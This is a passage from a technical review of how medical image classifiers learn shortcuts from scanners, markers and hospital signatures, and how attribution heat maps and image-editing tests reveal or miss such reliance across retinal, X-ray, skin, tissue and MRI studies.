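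On the real photograph, then, the two maps probably differed because of how the network responded to the pictures along each path. Blurring changes a pixel at a rate proportional to how much it differs from its immediate neighbours. A microaneurysm therefore fades under the lightest blur, while the middle of a flat clipped patch stays the same until the blur is wide enough to reach it from the edge. In the tests on everyday photographs, most of the score for a Maltese dog built up at blur widths between 0 and 3, and most of the score for a steel arch bridge between 3 and 6.

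If the retinopathy classifier's score also comes mostly from fine detail, the spot changes mostly in pictures where the gradients are small, so its attribution is low. This is correct if the classifier never uses the spot, but a classifier that responds to overexposure only when the rest of the retina is sharp could produce the same map.

### Agreement with the lesions

Xu and colleagues also compared the methods on 141 retinal images for which they had outlines of the lesions.

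| Method | AUC (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur IG | 0.831 | 0.293 | 0.061 |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.828 | 0.307 | 0.062 |
| Integrated gradients, random references | 0.827 | 0.344 | 0.060 |
| Integrated gradients, black and white references | 0.818 | 0.296 | 0.062 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.817 | 0.249 | 0.058 |
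| XRAI | 0.805 | 0.285 | 0.068 |

The AUC here is the AUROC, which measures how well the map separates pixels inside the lesion outlines from pixels outside them. F1 combines the share of highlighted pixels that lie in a lesion with the share of lesion pixels that are highlighted. The mean absolute error is the average absolute difference per pixel between the map and the outlines.

Blur IG has the best AUC, but only by 0.003, and its F1 is well below that of integrated gradients with random references, the method that marked the artefact. Grad-CAM, which the researchers had rejected as too coarse, has the lowest error. These averages can't show much about a single spot. If the spot covers 1% of the pixels outside the lesions, moving it from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes the AUC by at most 0.01.

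The comparison also assumes that a good map marks lesions. Boreiko, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for the detection of diabetic retinopathy from retinal fundus images*, warn that gradient-based maps often fail to mark lesions reliably. But a map that correctly showed reliance on an artefact would score worse, as it would on Geiger and colleagues' measure.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that every method is biased, integrated gradients towards colour and Blur IG towards shape. On the baboon photograph, Blur IG highlighted the head and limbs. An overexposed patch is bright but has little shape, so Blur IG could plausibly miss it even when the classifier uses it.

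### Was it a misattribution?

Calling the highlight a misattribution assumes that the spot did not affect the classifier's score. The paper's reasons for assuming this are that the spot isn't a lesion and that Blur IG did not mark it. But a classifier may use a spot that isn't a lesion, even though it shouldn't, and Blur IG is just another attribution method with a different bias, so the disagreement between the two methods doesn't show which is right.

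Mukund Sundararajan co-wrote both this paper and the one that introduced integrated gradients. In the earlier paper, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that errors of the model and of the attribution method are "hard to tease apart". They had looked for an experiment that could separate the two but found none they trusted, so they argued from axioms instead.

Xu and colleagues checked the classifier's behaviour for one of their everyday photographs, which showed a container that it had classified as eggnog. Blur IG marked the packaging label, and the other methods marked the top of the container. The classifier called similar containers without the packaging label "water jug", which supports the Blur IG map. The researchers report no similar check for the retinal photograph, such as removing the spot and running the classifier again.

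Their interpretation is still plausible. The meaningless spots on the second photograph suggest that noise references produce false highlights with this classifier, and the arithmetic of integrated gradients tends to give bright pixels higher attributions. But this is one highlight on one photograph, and the classifier may have been using the spot.

### What removing the spot would show

Suppose the classifier gives the photograph a score of 0.90. Someone then replaces the spot with the optic disc as it would have looked at the correct exposure, leaves the lesions unchanged and runs the classifier again.

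If the score stays at 0.90, the spot made no difference to this prediction and the highlight was misleading, as Xu and colleagues say. The classifier might still respond to overexposure in other patients, because the lesions alone could be keeping the score high here. Adding the same spot to a photograph of a healthy eye would test this. A rise from 0.05 to 0.30, for example, would show that the classifier responds to the spot.

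A fall to 0.60 would mean that integrated gradients was right to mark the spot and Blur IG had missed something the classifier used. The classifier might have learned a shortcut, or it might have mistaken the spot for a hard exudate, which *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) notes is yellow-white. If overexposed photographs in the training data were no more likely than others to come from diseased eyes, there was no correlation for the classifier to learn, and a mistaken exudate would be the better explanation.

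The score could also rise, say to 0.97. The classifier may use the disc as a suppressor for flash strength, and the overexposed disc had made it give the exudates less weight. Or the replacement may have added something to the disc, such as a few faint vessels that resemble the new growth in the second photograph.

Editing an image can itself change a classifier's output, so any of these changes would have to be larger than the change from the same edit on a disc with no spot.

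### Highlights on the circular border

A retinal photograph is a bright circle on a black background, and the edge of the circle comes from the camera. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) found that some of their heat maps highlighted this edge.

They had trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict characteristics such as age, sex, blood pressure and body mass index (BMI). Three ophthalmologists then looked at 100 heat maps for each characteristic, without knowing which characteristic a map was for, and ticked the features it highlighted. "Nonspecific features" covered maps that highlighted the border as well as maps that highlighted the whole image evenly.

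| Prediction | Blood vessels | Optic disc | Nonspecific features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Sex | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 29% | 5% | 97% |
| BMI | 1% | 6% | 99% |

Poplin and colleagues suggest that information about diastolic pressure and BMI may be spread diffusely over the image. The BMI predictions were poor in any case, with an average error of 3.29 compared with 3.62 for always guessing the mean. The improvement over that baseline was larger for diastolic pressure, where the error fell from 7.83 to 6.42 mmHg.

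If the networks used the border as a shortcut, they couldn't have been using it to tell camera models apart, because the blood pressure and BMI figures all came from UK Biobank, a British health study that used a single model of Topcon camera. The border might still carry information about how the operator framed the eye. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that pretrained image models are sensitive to the retina's scale and position in the frame.

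The heat maps can't settle the question, because they came from different networks than the published predictions did. Poplin and colleagues made the maps with soft attention, in which a network learns a weight for each region as part of its calculation, and they trained separate, smaller and less powerful models to do this. The border highlights show where those models put their weights, and the main models may have used other regions.

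Researchers can also build a classifier with less opportunity to use the border. In *Look at What Matters*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained a retinopathy grader that scores learned visual patterns and counts only those inside the retina. They also penalised patterns that kept responding at the same coordinates from image to image. The penalty raised average agreement with the doctors' grades on unfamiliar data sets only slightly, from 0.756 to 0.761. When they switched patterns off one by one, those most tied to fixed positions did not necessarily affect the grade most.

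### Doctors who used the heat maps

A false highlight can mislead a doctor as well as a developer. *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019) tested how integrated-gradients heat maps affect diagnosis. Ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 retinal images from 1,612 people with diabetes. They worked with no help, with a chart of the classifier's predicted grades, or with both the chart and a heat map. About 70% of the images showed no retinopathy, according to Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* (2019).

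The results below are for detecting moderate or worse disease. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the doctors caught, and specificity is the share of the other cases that they correctly cleared.

| Condition | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and heat map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Most of the benefit came from the predicted grades. If 100 in 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, doctors who saw the heat map as well as the grades would catch about one more case and raise about five more false alarms, but these differences are within the margins of error. On the full five-grade scale, grades plus heat maps made doctors more accurate for patients with retinopathy and less accurate for patients without it.

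The maps may be more useful on difficult images. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading*, an earlier summary with nine doctors and 1,804 images, reports extra benefit when image quality was low, or when disease was present but the classifier was uncertain. For diseased cases, the doctors chose the exact grade 47.5% of the time without help, 56.9% with predicted grades, and 61.5% with both predicted grades and heat maps. The classifier alone reached 57.5%.

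*Improving the Effectiveness of Diabetic Retinopathy Models* (Sayres and Krause, 2018), Google's announcement of the study, described the heat maps as showing the regions that "most strongly drove" the predictions. A doctor who believed that could mistake a highlighted camera artefact in a photograph of a healthy eye for a lesion. Such mistakes might explain some of the lost accuracy in patients without retinopathy, but the published figures don't separate highlights on artefacts from highlights on healthy tissue.

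A later reader study, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used boxes instead of a heat map to mark the patches that contributed most to the prediction, with up to 12 boxes per photograph. The researchers told the six ophthalmologists beforehand that some boxes might contain only healthy retina.

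## Comparisons between hospitals in X-ray studies

Xu and colleagues had one highlighted spot on one retinal photograph, and they did not measure whether the spot changed the classifier's score. Researchers who study X-rays have usually started instead by testing a classifier on images from several hospitals. When its results change, they look for a reason, often with heat maps.

### A shortcut created by pooling two hospitals

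*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one classifier on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for external tests. The table gives the AUROC for each classifier.

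| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two classifiers that were each trained at one hospital did worse at the other's hospital, by more than chance would explain. Both also did worse in Indiana than at the hospital where they were trained, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so those differences could be due to chance.

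The classifier's AUROC was 0.931 on the pooled test, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when the researchers tested it on each hospital separately. This is a real case of the effect in the first section's two-clinic example. A rule that ignores the picture and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reaches 0.861 on the pooled test. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that this AUROC compares, the diseased image comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. The published figures imply that the classifier ranked almost all of those pairs correctly.

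The classifier's score fell from 0.931 in the pooled test to 0.815 in Indiana because the pooled figure was too high, not because it read Indiana's X-rays badly. It did about as well there as it did within Mount Sinai, and better than either of the other two classifiers. Still, a hospital that relied on the pooled figure would have had many more false alarms than it expected. With the threshold set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the classifier raised a false alarm on 29% of the healthy images in the pooled test and on 77% of those in Indiana.

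Zech and colleagues then varied the link between hospital and disease directly. They drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. In the table below, the "hospital alone" column is calculated from the pneumonia rates, and the other two are the measured AUROCs.

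| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Pooled test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the classifier performed about the same in Indiana as at the training hospitals. With unequal rates, it scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. Unfamiliar machines can't explain this pattern, because the training hospitals and the Indiana images were the same every time. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in performance between hospitals. How much the shortcut lowered performance in Indiana is less certain, because each Indiana figure has a margin of error of about ±0.09 or ±0.10.

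*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcut learning. Here, adding data from the second hospital made the shortcut available.

### Heat maps from a different network

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. All the heat maps they present came from this network, not from a pneumonia classifier.

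The method resembles Grad-CAM in that it scores the 49 cells of a 7-by-7 grid. For each cell, the researchers calculated how confidently the network would name the NIH from that cell's values alone. Over 100 NIH images, an average of 36 cells passed 95% confidence, and no image had fewer than 21. The corners were especially strong. (In a network this deep, a cell's values can also depend on pixels well outside its own square, so this doesn't quite prove that 36 separate parts of the image each gave the hospital away.)

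To find the strongest cells in a single image, Zech and colleagues subtracted the scores for the other two hospitals and then the image's average. The maps highlight the metal token in the corner that marks left or right. The earlier calculation suggests that covering the token would not hide the hospital. The maps don't show this because the subtraction removed everything that was spread evenly over the image. Zech and colleagues suspect that this evenly spread signal comes from differences in scanning protocol, image processing and file compression.

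These maps show what drove the prediction of the hospital, although Wang and colleagues, in their survey of interpretability, describe them as showing that the side markers drove the prediction of the outcome. The experiment with unequal rates shows that the pneumonia classifier used something about the hospital. That could have been the side markers, but the study did not test their effect on a pneumonia score.

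The same problem can occur within a single hospital. Mount Sinai used portable machines on its wards and in its emergency department, and 41.1% of the ward images showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of the emergency images. A network trained to tell the two departments apart classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers noticed why this was easy only when they looked through the images by hand. The emergency department had machines from another manufacturer, and the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed and with distinctive lettering.

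### Matching patients by scanner and department

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) used X-rays from one health system, Mount Sinai's, and changed which patients were in the test set. The dataset had 23,557 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients, taken on 12 machines, and about 3% of the images showed a fracture. A network trained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. The researchers compressed these to ten and fitted a simple formula to predict fracture from them.

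Formulas of the same kind predicted all 19 of the other variables they tried better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for telling apart the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the two most common brands, and 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority. (A recent paper on software for detecting shortcuts, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, cites this study for scanner identity predicting fracture perfectly. The perfect score was for recognising the scanner.)

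The model predicted fracture from X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78, while predictions from hospital records such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority reached 0.89 without the image.

Badgeley and colleagues tested how much of the 0.78 came from the fracture itself by pairing each X-ray that showed a fracture with one from the most similar patient who had none. They repeated this several times, matching on more variables each time.

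| Fracture-free patients in the test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables | 0.52 |

In the last test, the scanner and the department no longer predicted who had a fracture, and the classifier performed close to chance. The drop to 0.67 is harder to interpret. Part of it may be unrelated to the scanner, because age and weight change how a hip looks on an X-ray. But matching patients on pain and falls also happened to even out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners, so the scanner may explain part of the drop too.

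Badgeley and colleagues checked whether matching makes the test too hard for any classifier, using a hip fracture classifier that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUROC was 0.99 on both random and matched patients, although there were fewer variables to match on. The Adelaide classifier was trained on twice as many images, used a separate network to find the hip and crop the picture to it, and took images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels instead of 299 by 299.

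The Mount Sinai classifier was weak by design, because the researchers wanted to compare many simple models quickly. Its input was the ten numbers that captured the most variation between X-rays, and the model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of them. The input therefore contained a lot of information about the scanner and probably little about a thin fracture line. The collapse in the classifier's performance shows that a classifier may rely on the scanner when its input contains little information about the disease, but not that fracture classifiers in general do.

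Matching shows, without relying on heat maps, that the classifier's success depended on these variables as a group. It does not show where in the image the variables left traces, or whether the classifier responded to the scanner or to something else that differs between departments.

### COVID-19 and the swapped markers

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams built training sets by taking all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negatives from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a set with 112,120 negative images from the NIH and 408 positive images from an online collection, drawn largely from figures in scientific papers. Their second set had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative images from hospitals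 in the Valencia region of Spain. Its positives and negatives also came from separate collections, but the region and the research team were the same.

The classifiers trained on the first set did very well on held-out images from that set but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Spanish set. The researchers had expected training on the Spanish set to work better, but those classifiers also did well on images from their own set and poorly on images from the other.

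Something other than a shortcut could cause a drop like this, and DeGrave and colleagues tested some other explanations. They found the same drop with simpler networks. They also found it when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, which they tried because a patient can have the virus and a normal X-ray.

They then drew heat maps with expected gradients, using COVID-negative training images as references. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also marked the R and L lettering, arrows left over from journal figures, the image edges and the outline of the heart. In one COVID-positive image, the map marked only the diaphragm.

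DeGrave and colleagues defend the method because it provably gives no importance to unimportant pixels, but that guarantee covers only pixels that never affect the output for any image. White lettering in a dark corner could be strongly highlighted even if it had only a small influence on the score, so these maps alone couldn't show how much the lettering mattered.

The researchers measured the effect of the side markers by swapping the patches that held them between one positive and one negative X-ray, then running the classifier again. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's fell by 5.63, which divides them by about 280. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much. The classifier was probably responding to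 the style or position of the letters, and not only to their brightness, because both marker patches contained bright lettering.

Going by the reported p-value, four of the random swaps raised the negative image's score more than the marker did, so other features of the image also affected the score. One may have been the patient's position, because moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they usually appear in positive images, also raised the score.

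The performance gap suggests that the classifier relies on something specific to its training sources. The researchers used the heat maps to find candidates to test, and the swap confirmed one of them for that pair of images.

DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and vice versa. It changed the markers and borders as well as the lungs. The generator learned differences between the two collections, which a classifier may or may not use. But the classifiers usually gave a different prediction for the converted images, so they must have been using some of the altered features.

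Differences in sharpness or contrast would be much harder to spot on a heat map, since they affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests for them with networks that each detect one such property. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, that property is available as a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, an open collection put together by computer scientists, but neither was a shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals.

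### Highlighted lettering that made little difference

Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his collaborators tested what happens when the lettering is hidden. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes their experiment, which used 40,561 X-rays of arms, wrists and hands from a Stanford collection and did not compare hospitals. They trained one classifier to tell normal from abnormal on the original images, a second on images with a black box over the lettering, and a third on the lettering alone. A radiologist then looked at heat maps for 500 test images.

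The maps emphasised the lettering in 89% of cases with the original images, and bones and other anatomy in 91% with the lettering covered. The AUROC was 0.844 for the original images, 0.857 with the lettering covered and 0.638 for the lettering alone.

The last figure shows that the lettering carried some information about the label. But a classifier with access only to the lettering reached just 0.638, so the first classifier must have got much of its 0.844 from the anatomy, even though its heat maps mostly highlighted other areas. Either the lettering had a modest effect that the maps exaggerated, or it moved many scores up or down without changing the ranking much. The second classifier's maps don't show which explanation is right, because it was a newly trained network and the black box over the lettering left little there to highlight.

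In a study from Leeds, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) found much the same mismatch. They trained ten published model designs on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospital centres, then tested them on 824 held-out images from the same national database, 11,204 images from Leeds (which had supplied no training data) and 852 images from a hospital in Granada.

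The best of the ten models had an AUROC of 0.75 on the national test set, 0.78 in Leeds and 0.71 in Granada. Only one did worse in Leeds than on the national test set, and only by 0.02. Many of the original papers had reported figures above 0.90.

Harkness and colleagues made heat maps for the best classifier's correct positive predictions in Leeds. Grad-CAM highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A more detailed gradient-based map also highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and lettering, which the researchers call possible shortcuts.

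If the classifier relied on the highlighted wires and letters, this did no visible harm in Leeds. The method may partly explain the highlights, because plain gradients tend to mark sharp edges, and wires and letters have many. The classifier might also have used the wires successfully, since very ill patients in Leeds are connected to monitors too.

The researchers also retrained their three best designs on images cropped to a rectangle around the lungs, which removes most lettering. Performance in Leeds got slightly worse, with the best design's AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.77. They suggest that the cropped classifiers had lost their shortcuts. However, the difference is no larger than the variation between repeated training runs, so the lettering can't have improved performance much unless the cropped classifier used something else in its place. Wires and tubes that cross the chest were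 possible substitutes, because they were still in view and the new heat maps marked them.

### When hospitals differ in more than their machines

The drop in Granada illustrates how little a performance gap between hospitals can show by itself. In the British data, an image counted as positive if the patient had a positive swab within a six-week window around the X-ray, whereas in Granada the swab had to be within 24 hours of the X-ray. The same X-ray could therefore be labelled differently in the two countries.

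The patients also differed. Of the 426 positive images from Granada, 76 looked normal to radiologists, and the best classifier missed 99% of those. It missed about 94% of the mild cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. The classifier would therefore do worse at any hospital with many mild cases, whether or not it relied on a shortcut. The Granada images also all came from one type of scanner and were selected and cropped by hand.

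The same caution applies to the pneumonia study. Mount Sinai's software counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients. Zech and colleagues list both as likely reasons for the difference in pneumonia rates, and say they could not fully assess other causes of the differences between hospitals.

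A classifier's performance can also drop between two sets of X-rays from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a COVID-19 classifier on X-rays collected at one institution up to February 2021. Its AUROC was 0.76 on held-out images from that set and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, which ran to January 2022.

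DeGrave and colleagues warn that a classifier can also pass an external test by using a shortcut that both hospitals share. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and these networks still worked on images from the other set of hospitals. If either feature is linked to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can rely on it in both and still do well on the external test.

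Beam direction is a realistic example of a shortcut. Staff normally take chest X-rays from back to front, but they take them from front to back when patients are too ill to get into position. In the British training data, 83% of the positive images were front to back, compared with 65% of the negative ones. A classifier that used only beam direction would have an AUROC of 0.59 on data with those proportions, and about the same at any hospital with similar proportions. The best classifier raised more false alarms on front-to-back images in Leeds. All the Granada images were back to front, so the shortcut could not help there, which is another possible reason for the lower result.

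Heat maps may not reveal that a classifier uses beam direction. The apparent size and outline of the heart change with beam direction, and the Leeds maps often marked the edges of the heart. Harkness and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifier used beam direction, but a doctor could just as easily conclude that it used anatomy.

The patient's sex, age and race may be shared in the same way. Cajas and colleagues looked for traces of all three in the internal values of networks that had processed chest X-rays from two American collections. They ran 13 detection methods, three of which gave false positives on artificial data that contained no traces. Of the other ten, between three and five detected sex in one collection, depending on the network, and two or three did in the other. Detecting these traces doesn't show that a diagnosis would depend on them.

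Some shortcuts come from medical practice that is the same almost everywhere. A classifier that relied on chest drains, as Kina and Petersen's did, could therefore do well in many external tests. Zech and colleagues point out that in an emergency department, it might miss patients with a collapsed lung who had not yet been given a drain.

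## Device traces in skin, tissue, MRI and photoacoustic images

The metal token on a chest X-ray sits in a corner, where a heat map can mark it and a researcher can cover it. The rest of the hospital signature that Zech and colleagues found was spread evenly over the image, so neither is possible. Other kinds of medical image contain both localised and image-wide traces. Those in skin photographs are mostly visible objects, while those in tissue slides and scans are mostly differences in colour, texture and noise that cover the whole image and that people often can't see.

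### Ink and coloured patches on skin

Doctors sometimes mark a mole with violet surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested how this ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They used three sets of images, each with 130 lesions. According to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), the ink raised the melanoma scores of harmless moles, and the resulting false alarms significantly reduced specificity.

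The ink is a mark on the patient, not an acquisition artefact, but it could become a shortcut in the same way. If doctors mostly mark the moles that worry them, ink will be more common on melanomas in the training data. But the classifier could also have given higher scores because the purple shape was unfamiliar.

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) helps to separate these explanations by studying another visible object, the coloured patch used for colour calibration in some skin images. In the large public collection they used, 46% of the benign lesions had a patch beside them and none of the malignant lesions did. They trained a standard network on these images, then edited the test images and ran the classifier again.

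An image generator removed the patches by painting skin over them. The classifier had correctly classified 99.9% of the benign images with patches as benign, but this fell to 78.8% after the patches were painted over. Painting over random ovals in images without patches made little difference to most scores, so the painting itself probably didn't cause the drop.

The patch explains only part of the 99.9%. The classifier correctly labelled 78.8% of the benign images whose patches had been removed, but only 53.7% of those that never had a patch. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches may have appeared beside lesions that were more obviously benign.

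Adding patches to malignant images had a much larger effect. The share of these cancers that the classifier detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. The researchers had excluded images where the patch covered part of the lesion. Painting skin over the area where each patch would go did not produce the same large drops.

Even a classifier retrained on images with the patches painted out caught only 51.2% of the cancers when patches appeared, down from 83.9% without them. Its training images showed no patches, so it couldn't have learned to associate them with benign lesions. Part of the original classifier's response to patches may therefore have been a reaction to a strange object, and the same could be true of the ink.

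Nauta and colleagues did not use heat maps in these tests. They argue that editing shows the effect of an artefact over a whole collection, without anyone having to inspect maps image by image. But someone has to know about the artefact already, and software has to be able to outline it. They did find by accident that the malignancy score sometimes dropped when the random ovals covered ruler markings, which are more common beside malignant lesions in this collection.

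### Dark corners that look like melanoma

The dark corners that a dermatoscope leaves are also more common in melanoma images, as the first section described. Pewton and colleagues trained their classifier only on images without dark corners, which removed that link from the training data. They then tested it on 4,124 images with dark corners, half of which showed melanoma, and again after software had filled in the corners from the surrounding skin.

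| Size of dark corners | Melanomas caught | Other lesions cleared | Melanomas caught, corners filled in | Other lesions cleared, corners filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 86% | 32% | 86% | 30% |
| Medium | 91% | 24% | 88% | 30% |
| Large | 99% | 1% | 72% | 50% |

The classifier classified almost every image with large dark corners as melanoma. It can't have learned this from a correlation, because no training image had dark corners. Pewton and colleagues point out that melanomas are often dark brown or black, so the classifier probably mistook the corners for the disease, much as a retinopathy classifier can mistake dust for a haemorrhage.

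Small dark corners made almost no difference, yet the classifier correctly classified only about a third of the benign lesions in those images. Something else about the test images must have caused most of those false positives. The overall AUROC supports this. It was 0.88 on held-out images without dark corners and 0.61 on the test images, and filling in the corners raised it only to 0.65.

The heat maps fit these results fairly well. In the examples that Pewton and colleagues show, Grad-CAM marked almost only the dark region when the corners were large, mostly the top of the frame when they were medium, and mostly the lesion, plus one corner, when they were small. The highlight on large corners was probably correct, since filling them in changed so many predictions.

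Moleanalyzer Pro, a commercial classifier, had a similar weakness. Pewton and colleagues describe an experiment by Sies and colleagues in which it handled small and medium dark corners but raised significantly more false alarms when the corners were large.

### Stains that identify the hospital

Tissue slide images take more preparation than most medical images. A laboratory freezes the tissue or fixes it in formalin, cuts it into thin slices, stains them with haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink), and scans the slides. The stain recipe, staining time and scanner settings all vary between hospitals.

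Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, looked for these differences in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals. They trained networks to identify the hospital each slide came from. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across six types of cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical details, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients probably explain little of the slide-based networks' performance.

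A pathologist can see some of these differences, because one hospital's slides may be pinker than another's. But the AUROC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 with every colour correction the researchers tried, including two that turned the slides grey. The corrections barely changed measures of fine texture, which also varied between hospitals.

Howard and colleagues compared the effect of stain with that of biology by training networks to pick out 23 of 69 patients from a single hospital. They varied how many of the 23 had tumours without oestrogen receptors, a difference visible in the tissue, and how many had slides with an artificially altered stain. When all 23 had the altered stain, the networks picked them out perfectly. Converting the slides to greyscale reduced the AUROC only to 0.934.

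The researchers then tested whether cancer classifiers use the hospital's signature, which the results above do not show. They compared two ways of splitting the data. The usual way splits the patients at random, so most hospitals supply both training and test slides. The other keeps all of a hospital's slides together, so the classifier is never tested on a hospital it trained on. They did this for 58 patient and tumour characteristics, and the table shows the AUROC for some of those affected most.

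| Characteristic | Hospitals shared | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |

Of the 56 characteristics that the classifiers could predict in the usual test, 51 had a lower AUROC when the hospitals were kept apart, and 20 were no longer predictable. The average drop in AUROC over all 58 characteristics was 0.069. The classifiers still did well on most characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade.

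Keeping hospitals apart can also remove a real biological link if it exists at only one hospital. Some of the genetic changes were rare, so chance could explain part of their decline. The ancestry results have more support because Howard and colleagues examined the classifier's mistakes. Most of the breast cancer patients from the University of Chicago had African ancestry. When the training data included Chicago slides, the classifier was more likely to wrongly predict African ancestry for the hospital's patients without it. A classifier that recognised the hospital would make this mistake, but there were only three such patients.

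A network's internal values may contain information about which hospital a slide came from, even if the network was not trained to identify hospitals. *Biased data, biased AI* used 8,579 slides from the same collection to compare two networks with the same structure, one trained on images of everyday objects and the other, KimiaNet, trained to distinguish types of cancer. From these internal values, the researchers identified the hospital correctly 70% of the time with the first network and more than 86% with KimiaNet. Training on pathology slides therefore did not remove the hospital's signature. One possible reason is that KimiaNet was trained on this same collection, where the signature may help predict the type of cancer. The result does not show whether KimiaNet's own predictions depend on the signature, or how much hospital information remains in the larger pathology models that came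 later.

### MRI scanners and Alzheimer's disease

Most brain scans in large public collections come from scanners made by GE, Philips or Siemens. In *Effects of MRI scanner manufacturers in classification tasks with deep learning models*, Kushol, Parnianpour and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify the manufacturer from a scan. The networks were more than 98% accurate on three collections, and between 93% and 96% accurate on a fourth that drew on 21 centres.

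They then trained classifiers to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using scans from one manufacturer at a time. Before training, they removed the skull from each scan, evened out the brightness and aligned the brain to a standard template. The table gives the accuracy of their best classifier on two phases of a large Alzheimer's study.

| Training scans | Phase 1, same manufacturer | Phase 1, other two | Phase 2, same manufacturer | Phase 2, other two |
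|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE | 86% | 86% | 89% | 80% |
| Philips | 85% | 71% | 91% | 75% |
| Siemens | 88% | 79% | 86% | 83% |

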